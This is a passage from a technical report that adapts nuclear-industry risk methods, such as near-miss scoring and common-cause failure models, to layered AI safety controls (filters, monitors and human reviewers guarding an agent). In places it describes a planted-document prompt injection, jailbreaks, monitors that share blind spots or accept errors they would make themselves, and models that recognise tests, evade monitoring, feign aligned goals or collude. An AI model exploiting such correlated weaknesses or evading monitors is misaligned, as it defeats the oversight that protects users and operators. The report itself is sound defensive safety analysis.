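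If the regulator considers a successful unauthorised action one ten-thousandth as bad as core damage, the threshold becomes 0.01. Both near misses in the top row are then precursors and the blocked attempt is not, which seems about right. For an AI harm 100 times as bad as core damage, the threshold would be 10⁻⁸, so events the NRC would discard would count as precursors.

A risk model cannot determine the ratio of severities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) leaves the choice of risk tolerance to policymakers. It suggests that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with thresholds they set in advance. Policymakers may also reject the conversion formula. Many people consider one accident that kills 1,000 people worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each,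 and on that view the threshold for very large harms should be lower still.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* contains a published attempt at such a trade-off. It has six levels of severity, and a table that combines severity with probability to give a risk level from 0 to 9. These are the combinations that give a risk level of 4:

| Severity | Deaths (at least) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
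| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | 1 in 100 or higher |
| Tragic | 20 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Severe | 700 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Devastating | 40,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 |
| Extreme | 3.5 million | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |

The highest severity, at least 500 million deaths, gets a risk level of 6 or more even at a probability of one in 100 million. Multiplying each row's lowest death toll by the lowest probability gives 0.01 to 0.07 expected deaths, so a risk level of 4 means roughly the same expected number of deaths at every severity, much as the conversion formula requires.

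The company can't use these probabilities directly as near-miss thresholds, because they apply to a whole assessment period, such as one year or five, while a near-miss score assumes that the near miss has already occurred. Aviation standards have the same problem. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the US rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To compare a near-miss score with that frequency, the company would first have to multiply the score by how often such near misses occur.

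At 0.05 attempts a day, the invented company's agent makes about 18 attempts a year. Five in 1,000 of these get past both the filter and the monitor, which is about 0.09 a year. Multiplying by the score of 0.2 gives about 0.018 successful unauthorised actions a year, or about one every 55 years. The company can compare the 0.018 figure with a limit on yearly risk.

Some legislation already defines an end state for AI. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk that those models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Harm of this size is "catastrophic" under the law but only "tragic", the second-lowest of six levels, on the scale above. The law sets the size of the harm but not a probability, so a company scoring near misses against this end state would still have to choose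 a probability threshold.

### The "PRA for AI" framework

The severity scale belongs to a framework called PRA for AI, short for probabilistic risk assessment. It comes from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a nonprofit project, which publishes it with a spreadsheet for assessors. An assessment runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a property of the AI system from a taxonomy. It may be a capability such as planning, an area of knowledge such as biochemistry, a form of access such as an internet connection, or a part of society that the system could affect.
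2. Work out scenarios in which this property leads to harm, one causal step at a time.
3. Rate the severity of the harm at the end of each scenario.
4. Estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it, combine them, and place the result in one of nine bands, most of them a factor of ten wide.
5. Look up the risk level, and report the highest level found for each group of properties.

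One of its example scenarios resembles the cases in this report. An AI system answers questions by searching a collection of documents, and it can add outside documents to it. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The system stores the document, retrieves it later while handling a routine question, follows the instructions and forwards sensitive data to someone who shouldn't have it.

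The project's website, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, suggests initiating events for AI, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the system's training to refuse) followed by hostile use, fine-tuning that changes the system's behaviour, and a sudden jump in capabilities. A jailbreak works well as an initiating event because it happens at a definite time and requires the remaining layers to respond. A jump in capabilities is closer to a degraded condition. It may weaken every layer at once without requiring any of them to respond, so the company would score it over an exposure time.

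Under the framework, assessors record the system's guardrails, whether real or assumed, as background assumptions. They can also include a safeguard's failure as a step in a scenario. If testers attacking the system get past a filter 30% of the time, the assessor can use that rate as partial evidence for the step's probability, after considering how closely the test resembled the scenario.

The difference between these two treatments matters for scoring near misses. If an assessor records only that the system has a filter and a human reviewer, the model contains no failure probability for either. When the filter later fails, the assessor has no probability to change from 0.05 to 1.

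When team members still disagree after discussing their reasons, the framework adopts the highest of their estimates to avoid understating the risk. This is sensible for deciding whether to release a system, but it can distort a ranking of near misses. If the company doubled all three of its failure probabilities, the score of the blocked attempt would rise eightfold, while the score of the attempt that only the reviewer stopped would double. The serious event would then score 50 times as high as the routine one, instead of 200 times.

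### Models of misuse

Murray and colleagues designed their method mainly to assess the risk from people who misuse AI, as in cyberattacks. They calculate risk from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. They first estimate these for attackers who use little or no AI, and then ask experts how much AI would raise each number, given the AI's results on particular tests.

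Each estimate is a range with a most likely value. A computer draws random values from the ranges many times and calculates the risk each time, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. A developer can use the resulting distribution to find, for example, the chance that yearly damage exceeds a given sum. The same technique would suit near-miss scores. When a reviewer bases a failure probability on a few dozen test cases, "between 0.1 and 0.4, most likely 0.2" reflects the uncertainty better than 0.2 alone.

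*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks and represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each event to the events that depend on it. Each event also has a table of conditional probabilities.

Another proposal, by Jackson and colleagues, uses Bayesian networks to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that this network has separate nodes for mitigating controls and defences. Separate nodes suit near-miss scoring better than a list of assumptions because an analyst can set a failed control's node to "failed" and recalculate everything that depends on it. Under the failure memory rule, the control that worked keeps its ordinary failure probability.

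The probability tables in a Bayesian network grow exponentially with the number of causes. An event that depends on ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows, which are hard to fill because data on AI failures are sparse. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it awkward to represent an agent that reacts to a blocked command by trying something else.

### Do any of these methods score near misses?

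Neither the PRA for AI framework nor Murray and colleagues' six-step method includes a step for scoring a near miss that has occurred. Both estimate future risk, and the threshold proposal by Jackson and colleagues has a similar aim. But an analyst could turn some of their models into scoring tools with little extra work. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* gives this simplified formula for a misuse scenario:

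P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

If someone misused the system but no harm followed, the first two factors become 1 and the third is the near-miss score. The third factor covers everything that might have stopped the harm, so the analyst would have to split it into separate layers to distinguish an attack that the first filter blocked from one that a reviewer caught at the last moment.

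Touzet and colleagues recommend updating risk models as incidents and test results come in, which is different from scoring a near miss. Suppose the company based its 5% failure probability for the filter on five misses in 100 tests. The filter then misses a real attempt, and the monitor stops it. If the company adds this case to the record, its estimate of the filter's failure probability rises to 6/101, or about 0.059. The forecast chance of harm for the next attempt rises by about a fifth, from 0.001 to 0.0012. The near miss, however, scores 0.02. A company that only updates its forecasts would see a small correction to one parameter and could easily overlook how little protection was left after the filter failed.

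Near misses could also help test the risk models. Analysts can't check predictions of catastrophic AI accidents against real ones, because none have happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* considers near misses and precursors as possible substitutes but finds that they "are not well documented". To be useful for scoring, a record of a near miss would have to state which layers the attempt reached, what each one did, and whether the layers it didn't reach were working at the time.

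## Do safety layers fail independently?

The invented company multiplied the miss rates of its filter, monitor and reviewer, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. Chemical engineers do a similar calculation in layer-of-protection analysis, a simplified way of assessing accident risks at chemical plants. They multiply the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each protection layer. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's guidebook *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) sets three conditions for counting a layer. The layer must be able to stop the accident, someone must be able to check that it works, and it must not depend on the initiating event or on any part of another layer already counted.

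Suppose a tank overheats because a faulty temperature sensor reads too low. An alarm connected to that sensor will stay silent, so an engineer assessing the risk doesn't count it as a safety layer. If an alarm and an automatic shutdown share a different sensor, the engineer counts only one of them.

Suppose the AI company built its filter and its monitor from the same language model. A strict engineer would count them as one layer, so the attempt that the monitor stopped after the filter missed it would score 0.2 instead of 0.02. That score is probably too high, because the monitor sees the whole session while the filter sees only one command, and the monitor should therefore catch some of what the filter misses. The test gives only a yes or no answer, but scoring a near miss requires an estimate of how strongly the layers depend on each other.

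### Common-cause models

Nuclear analysts put a number on the dependence between similar components. Their simplest method, the beta-factor model, divides a component's failure probability Q into a part that affects it alone and a part that disables every component in its group at once. The factor β is the shared fraction:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Suppose the company runs two identical monitors. Each misses 10% of unauthorised attempts, and β is 0.1. The independent part is then 0.09 and the shared part 0.01, so:

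P(both miss) ≈ 0.09² + 0.01 = 0.0181

If two monitors each miss an attempt with probability 0.1 and fail independently, both miss it with probability 0.01. If the probability that both miss is instead 0.0181, then once one monitor has missed an attempt, the other misses it with probability 0.0181 ÷ 0.1, or about 0.18.

The error from assuming independence grows as the monitors get more reliable. If each monitor missed only one attempt in 1,000, the chance of a double miss would be one in a million if they failed independently, but with the same β it is about one in 10,000. Once one monitor fails, the other's failure probability is at least β, however reliable the two are on average. So the company could improve both monitors greatly and still get almost the same near-miss score.

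The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group. The NRC uses a more detailed version, the alpha-factor model, which takes from operating records how often a failure event disables exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. For three diesel generators that fail while running, the figures are 98.6% for one generator, 1.1% for two and 0.35% for all three. Each generator has a 2.7% chance of failing during its mission. Adding the independent failures to the NRC's results for shared causes gives the chance that the plant has no working generator:

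| Situation | If failures were independent | With shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| All three start in normal condition | 1.9×10⁻⁵ | 1.2×10⁻⁴ |
| One is out for planned maintenance | 7.2×10⁻⁴ | 9.5×10⁻⁴ |
| One has failed | 7.2×10⁻⁴ | 4.6×10⁻³ |

The plant has two generators left in both of the lower rows, but the risk is about five times higher when the missing one has failed than when it is out for planned maintenance. A failure, unlike planned maintenance, is evidence that something may be wrong with how the plant designs, maintains or operates its generators.

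These percentages depend on a long record of failures. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database that regulators from nine countries share because no single country sees enough common-cause events. It holds 2,197 events, and in 173 of them, about 8%, every redundant component failed. Human actions in design or operation caused most of these complete failures, and manufacturing defects were less important. The database has only ten events for digital control equipment. All the redundant components failed in five of them, which is worrying, but ten events are too few to give a reliable rate.

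For software with so few records, *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the measured β with an analyst's judgement. The analyst grades a group of components on seven points that affect its protection against shared failure, including testing, safety culture and the similarity of the components' inputs. The worst grade on every point makes the shared fraction 0.76, and the best makes it 0.0008. For the two monitors, the chance that the second misses what the first has missed would then range from 0.77 to 0.10. Input similarity alone accounts for almost a third of the worst total. The method makes the analyst's reasons visible, but the score depends heavily on the grades.

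### The NRC's rules after a failure

After one component fails, the NRC raises the failure probability of the remaining ones, even if they pass their tests, because leaving it unchanged would always understate the risk. In inspection cases, the analyst must also look at the underlying mistake rather than the part that broke. If poor maintenance burned out a fuse in one pump, it could also wear out a bearing in another, so the licensee can't rule out a shared cause by showing that the other fuses are intact.

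The NRC's handbook allows a few exceptions:

- The components may differ in some detail that prevents the cause from spreading. The NRC expects this to be extremely rare, because organisational problems usually affect all the equipment.
- The dependence may belong elsewhere in the model. If several valves share a power supply and it fails, the analyst should add the supply to the fault tree instead of treating the valves' failures as a statistical coincidence.
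- The plant may have a defence that goes well beyond normal practice. Staggered tests, separate rooms and different maintenance crews don't qualify, because plants have used them for years and the failure records already reflect their effect.
- In precursor analyses, if two components fail from different causes, the analyst can exclude any shared failure that includes both. Either one may still share its cause with a third.

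An AI company could use the same reasoning. If the filter let a command through because its server had crashed, and the monitor runs on different hardware, the crash is little reason to expect the monitor to fail too. But if the filter classified the command as harmless, the monitor may do the same, even if it correctly flags ten other commands the next morning.

It would be a mistake to copy the NRC handbook's rule for shared failures, which counts them only within groups of redundant components, nearly always of the same type and in the same system. The handbook acknowledges that this understates the risk, since valves or breakers in different systems can share a design or a maintenance crew. In 1998, for example, the packing failed in both a motor-driven and a steam-driven pump at Sequoyah, although the plant used two types of pump so that they would not fail together. The NRC leaves such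 cases out of its standard models because there are too few to estimate a rate, and tells analysts to treat them as an uncertainty. The rule still captures much of the dependence in a nuclear plant, which has many groups of identical components. But an AI company's safety layers are nearly all of different types, so the rule would leave out almost all of the dependence between them.

### Separate miss rates do not fix the score

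The company measured each layer's miss rate in a separate test: 5% for the filter, 10% for the monitor and 20% for the reviewer. Without knowing how these misses overlap, the company can't infer anything about the chance of harm after the filter fails.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 unauthorised attempts, the filter misses 50, the monitor 100 and the reviewer 200. If the filter's 50 are all among the monitor's 100, and those 100 are all among the reviewer's 200, every attempt that gets past the filter succeeds and a filter miss scores 1. But the three sets could also be entirely separate, since together they contain only 350 of the 1,000 attempts. In that case, no attempt gets past all three layers, and a filter miss scores 0. The test results are consistent with both cases and with every degree of overlap in between.

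The separate rates do limit the overall chance of harm, which can't exceed 5% per attempt because the filter stops the rest. They also limit the score when a later layer has a lower miss rate than the one that failed. If the filter misses a fraction a of attempts and the next layer misses a fraction b, then:

P(next layer misses, given that the filter missed) ≤ b ÷ a

The company's filter misses 5% of attempts. A monitor that missed only 1% of all attempts could miss at most a fifth of those that got past the filter. The company's monitor misses 10%, so based on these rates alone, it could miss every attempt that gets past the filter.

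Suppose the company now tests the monitor on attempts that the filter has missed and finds that it misses half of them. It still misses 10% of all attempts, and the reviewer still misses 20% of whatever arrives. The scores change as follows:

| What happened | Monitor independent of the filter | Monitor misses half of what the filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocked the attempt | 0.001 | 0.005 |
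| The filter missed it and the monitor stopped it | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| The filter and the monitor missed it and the reviewer stopped it | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The middle event is five times as serious as the company thought. The bottom score stays the same because the monitor's failure is already certain there. The company should also expect a successful unauthorised action about once every 11 years instead of once every 55.

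Accounting for dependence also gives different scores to two events that used to score the same. When someone switches the filter off by mistake, the monitor receives ordinary attempts and misses 10% of them, so an attempt that it stops during that time still scores 0.02. When the filter is on and misses an attempt, that attempt is probably hard to recognise, and the score is 0.1. The two events differ in the same way as the diesel generator in maintenance and the one that failed.

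The ten days without the filter now raise the chance of harm by about 0.0075, down from about 0.0095. The monitor tends to miss the same attempts as the filter, so the filter was adding less protection than the company believed.

### Why separately built layers miss the same things

Common-cause models cover failures that come from something the layers share, such as a component, a supplier or a maintenance crew. Layers that share nothing can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others.

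Eckhardt and Lee proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Engineers had hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write several versions of the same program and comparing the results. Let θ(x) be the chance that a version written by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. This measures how difficult the input is. If two teams work with no contact at all, then on that particular input:

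P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

The overall chance that both fail is the average of θ² over all the inputs the program will receive. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, equals the average of θ² minus the square of the average of θ. Rearranging that gives:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is that square plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. Since a variance can't be negative, two versions on average fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and exactly as often only if every input is equally hard.

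Suppose two teams build monitors for the company without sharing data, models or ideas. Of the unauthorised commands, 90% are plain and 10% are disguised. Each monitor misses 5% of the plain commands and 55% of the disguised ones.

| Type of command | Share of attempts | One monitor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Disguised | 10% | 0.55 | 0.3025 |
| All | 100% | 0.10 | 0.0325 |

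Each monitor misses 10% of attempts, and both miss 3.25%, so each misses 32.5% of the attempts that get past the other. The rate is higher because disguised attempts, which are a tenth of the total, make up more than half of those that get past one monitor. A third monitor, built just as separately, would miss 52% of the attempts that got past both.

This dependence is stronger than in the beta-factor example, and an investigator looking for a common cause would not find one. The theorem describes an average pair of versions, so a particular pair may do better or worse.

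Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989) to versions that different methods produce, so that what is hard for one may be easy for the other. The variance then gives way to a covariance, which measures whether the two find the same inputs hard:

P(both fail) = average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

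Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose the company replaces one of the monitors with a program that measures how much data leaves the server and ignores the wording of commands. It misses 1% of the disguised commands, which tend to move a lot of data, and 11% of the plain ones. Its overall miss rate is still 10%, but it misses only 5.5% of the attempts that the other monitor misses. Two replacements with identical test results would therefore give near-miss scores that differ by a factor of six.

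Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions, all from one specification, of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

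Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But the versions failed together too often for their failures to be plausibly independent. At least two failed on the same input 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as independence would predict, and eight failed together on two inputs.

One objection is that students who take similar courses make similar mistakes. In *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that some programmers had made the same logical error. Others had made seemingly unrelated errors in different parts of the program but still failed on the same inputs, because certain special cases caused trouble wherever they arose. Professional programmers would presumably have made fewer mistakes, but they would have faced the same special cases. Shorthill and colleagues mention a commercial example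 from 1990, in which four mathematics programs that different companies had written in different programming languages gave the same wrong results.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Most filters and monitors are now language models or contain one, so it matters whether different language models fail on the same inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers in three datasets. In the first, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. In the second, 71 models answered 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. In the third, 20 models rated how well résumés suited job descriptions.

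When two models on Helm both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually have more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

The 60% is the chance that two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so a company can't use it as a monitor's miss rate. Calculating the near-miss score requires the chance that the second model is wrong at all. If monitors can only answer "allow" or "block", any two that miss the same attack must have given the same wrong answer.

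Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. A judge accepted a wrong answer when it would have given the same answer, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. A monitor that checks an agent's reasoning can fail in the same way, by accepting a mistake that it would have made itself.

They also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of these applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so the gap is not all error, but it shows that 20 separate screens can add little when they use the same criteria.

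Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that is easier to turn into a near-miss score. They started from error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions by chance. Goel and colleagues' own measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was. For definite yes-or-no decisions, it reduces to the formula above.

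If two monitors each miss a fraction q of unauthorised attempts, and the company calculates k on those attempts alone, a little algebra gives the number it needs:

P(second monitor misses, given that the first missed) = q + k(1 − q)

If q is 0.1 and k is 0, this is 0.1, as it would be if the monitors failed independently. If k is 0.25, it is 0.325, the same as for the two monitors that faced disguised commands. If k is 1, it is 1, and the second monitor adds no protection.

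Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The mistakes of the more accurate models were more alike, even after correcting for chance. The models' similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions, so question difficulty does not explain most of this trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and using a different type of neural network did not seem to reduce the similarity much.

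The two studies are only partly independent evidence, because both took many of their models from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, though Kim and colleagues also found the pattern on Helm and the résumés. Part of the agreement between models may also come from faulty answer keys. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will be marked wrong for the same correct answer. The models also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and they answered exam questions or rated résumés rather than looking for unauthorised commands. The studies are good evidence that a company shouldn't assume two language models fail independently, but they don't measure k for the company's own layers.

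### Four ways for AI layers to fail together

For AI systems, it helps to distinguish four sources of dependence, because each calls for a different remedy.

**Shared training data.** Two developers may train their models on much of the same text and fine-tune them on the same public collections of attacks. If an attack is missing from those collections, both models may miss it. Buying the filter and the monitor from different developers doesn't solve this problem. The company deploying them would need to train one on attacks that the other has never seen.

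**Shared base models.** Developers often build a filter and a monitor by adapting the same existing model, so both inherit its blind spots. In Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data, two models' agreement on errors rose by about 7 percentage points if they had the same developer and about 8 if they had the same architecture. Average agreement was 30 points above chance, so changing the supplier would remove only part of the problem. Different suppliers may also provide the same model. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

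**Shared inputs.** If the filter and the monitor read the same log, and the log omits commands run inside a script, both will miss those commands however different their models are. Shorthill and colleagues treat a shared input as a separate reason for components to fail together, alongside a shared design and a shared functional requirement. The analyst can often represent this dependence exactly by giving the log its own place in the fault tree, as the NRC does with a shared power supply.

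Safety layers can fail together when one layer reads another's output. Suppose the reviewer sees the monitor's risk rating next to each command. When the monitor wrongly rates a command "low risk", the reviewer is likely to check it less carefully, so the monitor's mistake can cause the reviewer's. The reviewer's 20% miss rate, measured in a test without ratings, then no longer applies. Hiding the rating would make the reviewer more independent, but the reviewer would have to study every command with equal care, which may not be possible on a busy shift.

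The methods used to train AI systems to behave safely have the same problem. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) point out that if ten layers each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they are independent, and one in ten if they always fail together. They then check seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as an AI system pretending to share its developers' goals during training, or AI systems colluding with each other.

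Three of the techniques need few resources and fit current training methods. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another trains it on ratings by an AI system, and the third has a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai judge that all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Six of the seven techniques depend on a model generalising safely from its training to new situations.

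They find one promising combination, debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive system but fails if the two systems collude. Representation engineering alters the internal patterns that produce a model's behaviour. It isn't vulnerable to collusion, but a deceptive system might defeat it. In their table, the only weakness that the two methods clearly share is unsafe generalisation.

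Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and its treatment of one technique is inconsistent. They write that deception and collusion may be a problem for iterated amplification, which builds up a model's abilities from simpler tasks that a human has defined, but their table lists neither as a problem. A mark in the table also means only that a condition might make a technique fail, so two techniques with the same mark could still fail on different occasions. The analysis covers training methods but not monitoring, so most of these techniques would belong to a single layer in an event tree, the AI system's training to refuse, and a developer that used four of them would not add four forks to the tree.

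### Testing a layer on what the previous one missed

None of this makes extra layers pointless. The monitor that misses half of what the filter misses still halves the chance of harm, from 0.01 to 0.005 per attempt. Only a layer that misses everything the previous layers miss adds nothing. Dung and Mai argue that developers should often prefer techniques that fail in unusual ways, even if they fail more often, and the same applies to choosing a monitor:

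| | Misses, out of all attempts | Misses, out of those the filter missed | Chance of harm per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor X | 5% | 60% | 0.006 |
| Monitor Y | 30% | 20% | 0.002 |

Monitor X looks six times better than monitor Y when each is tested alone, but when placed between this filter and the reviewer, monitor Y makes harm a third as likely as monitor X does. Monitor X would be the better choice if the filter were often out of service, because monitor Y would then let through 30% of everything.

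To find the numbers in the second column, the company has to test its layers in sequence. It runs a large set of unauthorised commands through the filter and gives the ones the filter misses to the monitor. It then shows the reviewer the commands that both missed, mixed with routine ones so that the reviewer doesn't know it is a test.

Testing later layers on the commands that earlier layers miss takes many more test cases than testing each layer alone. With a 5% miss rate, the filter misses about 20 commands in a set of 400. If the monitor then misses ten of those 20, its true miss rate on such commands could reasonably be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Even if it catches all 20, the company can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 14%. A set of 2,000 commands would yield about 100 filter misses. If the monitor again missed half, the range would narrow to roughly 40% to 60%,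 and about 50 commands would remain for testing the reviewer.

The company must also know for certain which commands are unauthorised. It is safer for testers to write these commands themselves than to collect real commands and have another language model pick out the ones that the filter should have blocked. That model will tend to overlook the same commands as the filter and the monitor, as the judges did in Kim and colleagues' study. Those commands would then count as harmless, and the layers would look more independent than they are.

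The results apply only to that combination of layers. If the company retrains the filter to catch disguised commands, the filter's remaining misses will be of a different kind, and the monitor may be better or worse at catching them. The monitor's 50% miss rate then no longer holds, even though the monitor is unchanged.

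## Does a learned model have a stable failure probability?

Because a monitor's miss rate depends on which commands reach it, a failure probability on demand describes more than the layer itself. It assumes that:

- the component stays the same between the tests and the event that the analyst scores;
- the demands come from a defined population, and the tests represent that population;
- nothing steers the demands towards the component's weaknesses.

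An emergency diesel generator roughly meets these conditions, but a learned model may meet none of them. Mechanics replace the generator's worn parts with identical ones, nearly every demand requires it to start and carry a load, and a storm is no more likely when a fuel valve is stuck.

### The component changes

Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, argues that a neural network that stays fixed can have a failure distribution suitable for a risk model. If the network keeps learning in use, engineers must work out how each round of learning changed it. Most filters and monitors don't learn in use, but their suppliers replace them, sometimes without changing the name.

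*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two sets of results for ChatGPT-5, obtained through the same API about two months apart. In August the model showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones. By October the ratio had reversed. The August figures came from an earlier benchmark run, so a different set-up could explain part of the change. This is less likely because ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times. A company whose monitor used this API could have kept scoring near misses with a miss rate measured on an earlier version of the model.

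A model's failure probability can also depend on its settings, such as whether it reasons before answering. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned first, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a company could easily test a monitor with reasoning on and run it with reasoning off. Kaplan caused the damage deliberately and used small models, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

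A layer's miss rate can also change even if nobody changes the layer. A new tool may let the agent run scripts that the filter's tests never included, or a new prompt may lead the agent to describe its commands in more reassuring words. A new version of the agent can also change the miss rate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, although the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring.

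The company can retest the filter after each change, but small tests detect only large differences in its miss rate. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the miss rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, the company needs to test each version on about 435 unauthorised commands. Running the same commands through both versions usually reduces that number.

### Which commands count?

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With Germany's actual mix of cats and dogs, it would be about 90.7%.

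The monitor that misses 5% of plain commands and 55% of disguised ones has the same problem. Its miss rate is 10% if a tenth of the commands are disguised, and 30% if half of them are. Wiesbrock can correct the classifier's score because the ratio of cats to dogs is known. The company can't correct the monitor's miss rate this way, because its logs are an incomplete record of both how often unauthorised commands occur and what share of them are disguised.

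Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the tester's choices of attack method, definition of harm, assumed attacker and sampling can also change the measured rate while the model stays the same. Kaur works at a vendor's research lab, but this point doesn't depend on any vendor's data.

A near-miss score needs a defined population as well. If a monitor gives fixed answers and has just stopped a command, it will stop an identical command again, so the chance of harm on an exact repeat is zero. The failure memory rule still gives the monitor a chance of failing, because it might have missed another command of the same kind. The analyst has to decide what "the same kind" means:

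| Population | Monitor's miss rate (invented) | Test cases available |
|---|---|---|
| All unauthorised commands | 10% | 2,000 |
| Those that the filter misses | 50% | 100 |
| Those that the filter misses and that copy customer data | 75% | 8 |

The last row describes the event best, but eight test cases are too few for a reliable rate. The middle row is probably the best choice here. Whichever population the company chooses, it should use the same rule for every near miss it wants to compare.

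### Models that recognise tests

Even a test with the right mix of commands gives the wrong rate if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. This matters most for the agent itself, because tests of the agent are used to estimate both the probability that its refusal training fails and the expected rate of unauthorised attempts.

Some of the evidence from 2025 comes from models' written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of some test runs. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are lower bounds, since a model can recognise a test without saying so. Other researchers that year asked models to tell tests from real use, or looked for signs of recognition in their internal activations.

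*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which also recounts this history, directly measured how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. The score is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones.

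Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, not whether they act on it unprompted. Evidence on unprompted behaviour is mixed. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, but also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment because models can recognise when they are being tested.

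The company can't correct the agent's test results by adding a safety margin, because the error can go in either direction. A model may behave better in tests than in deployment because it infers that it is being watched, or worse because it infers that the servers are simulated and its actions have no consequences.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the monitor catches all 3,000 unauthorised commands in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

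(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001

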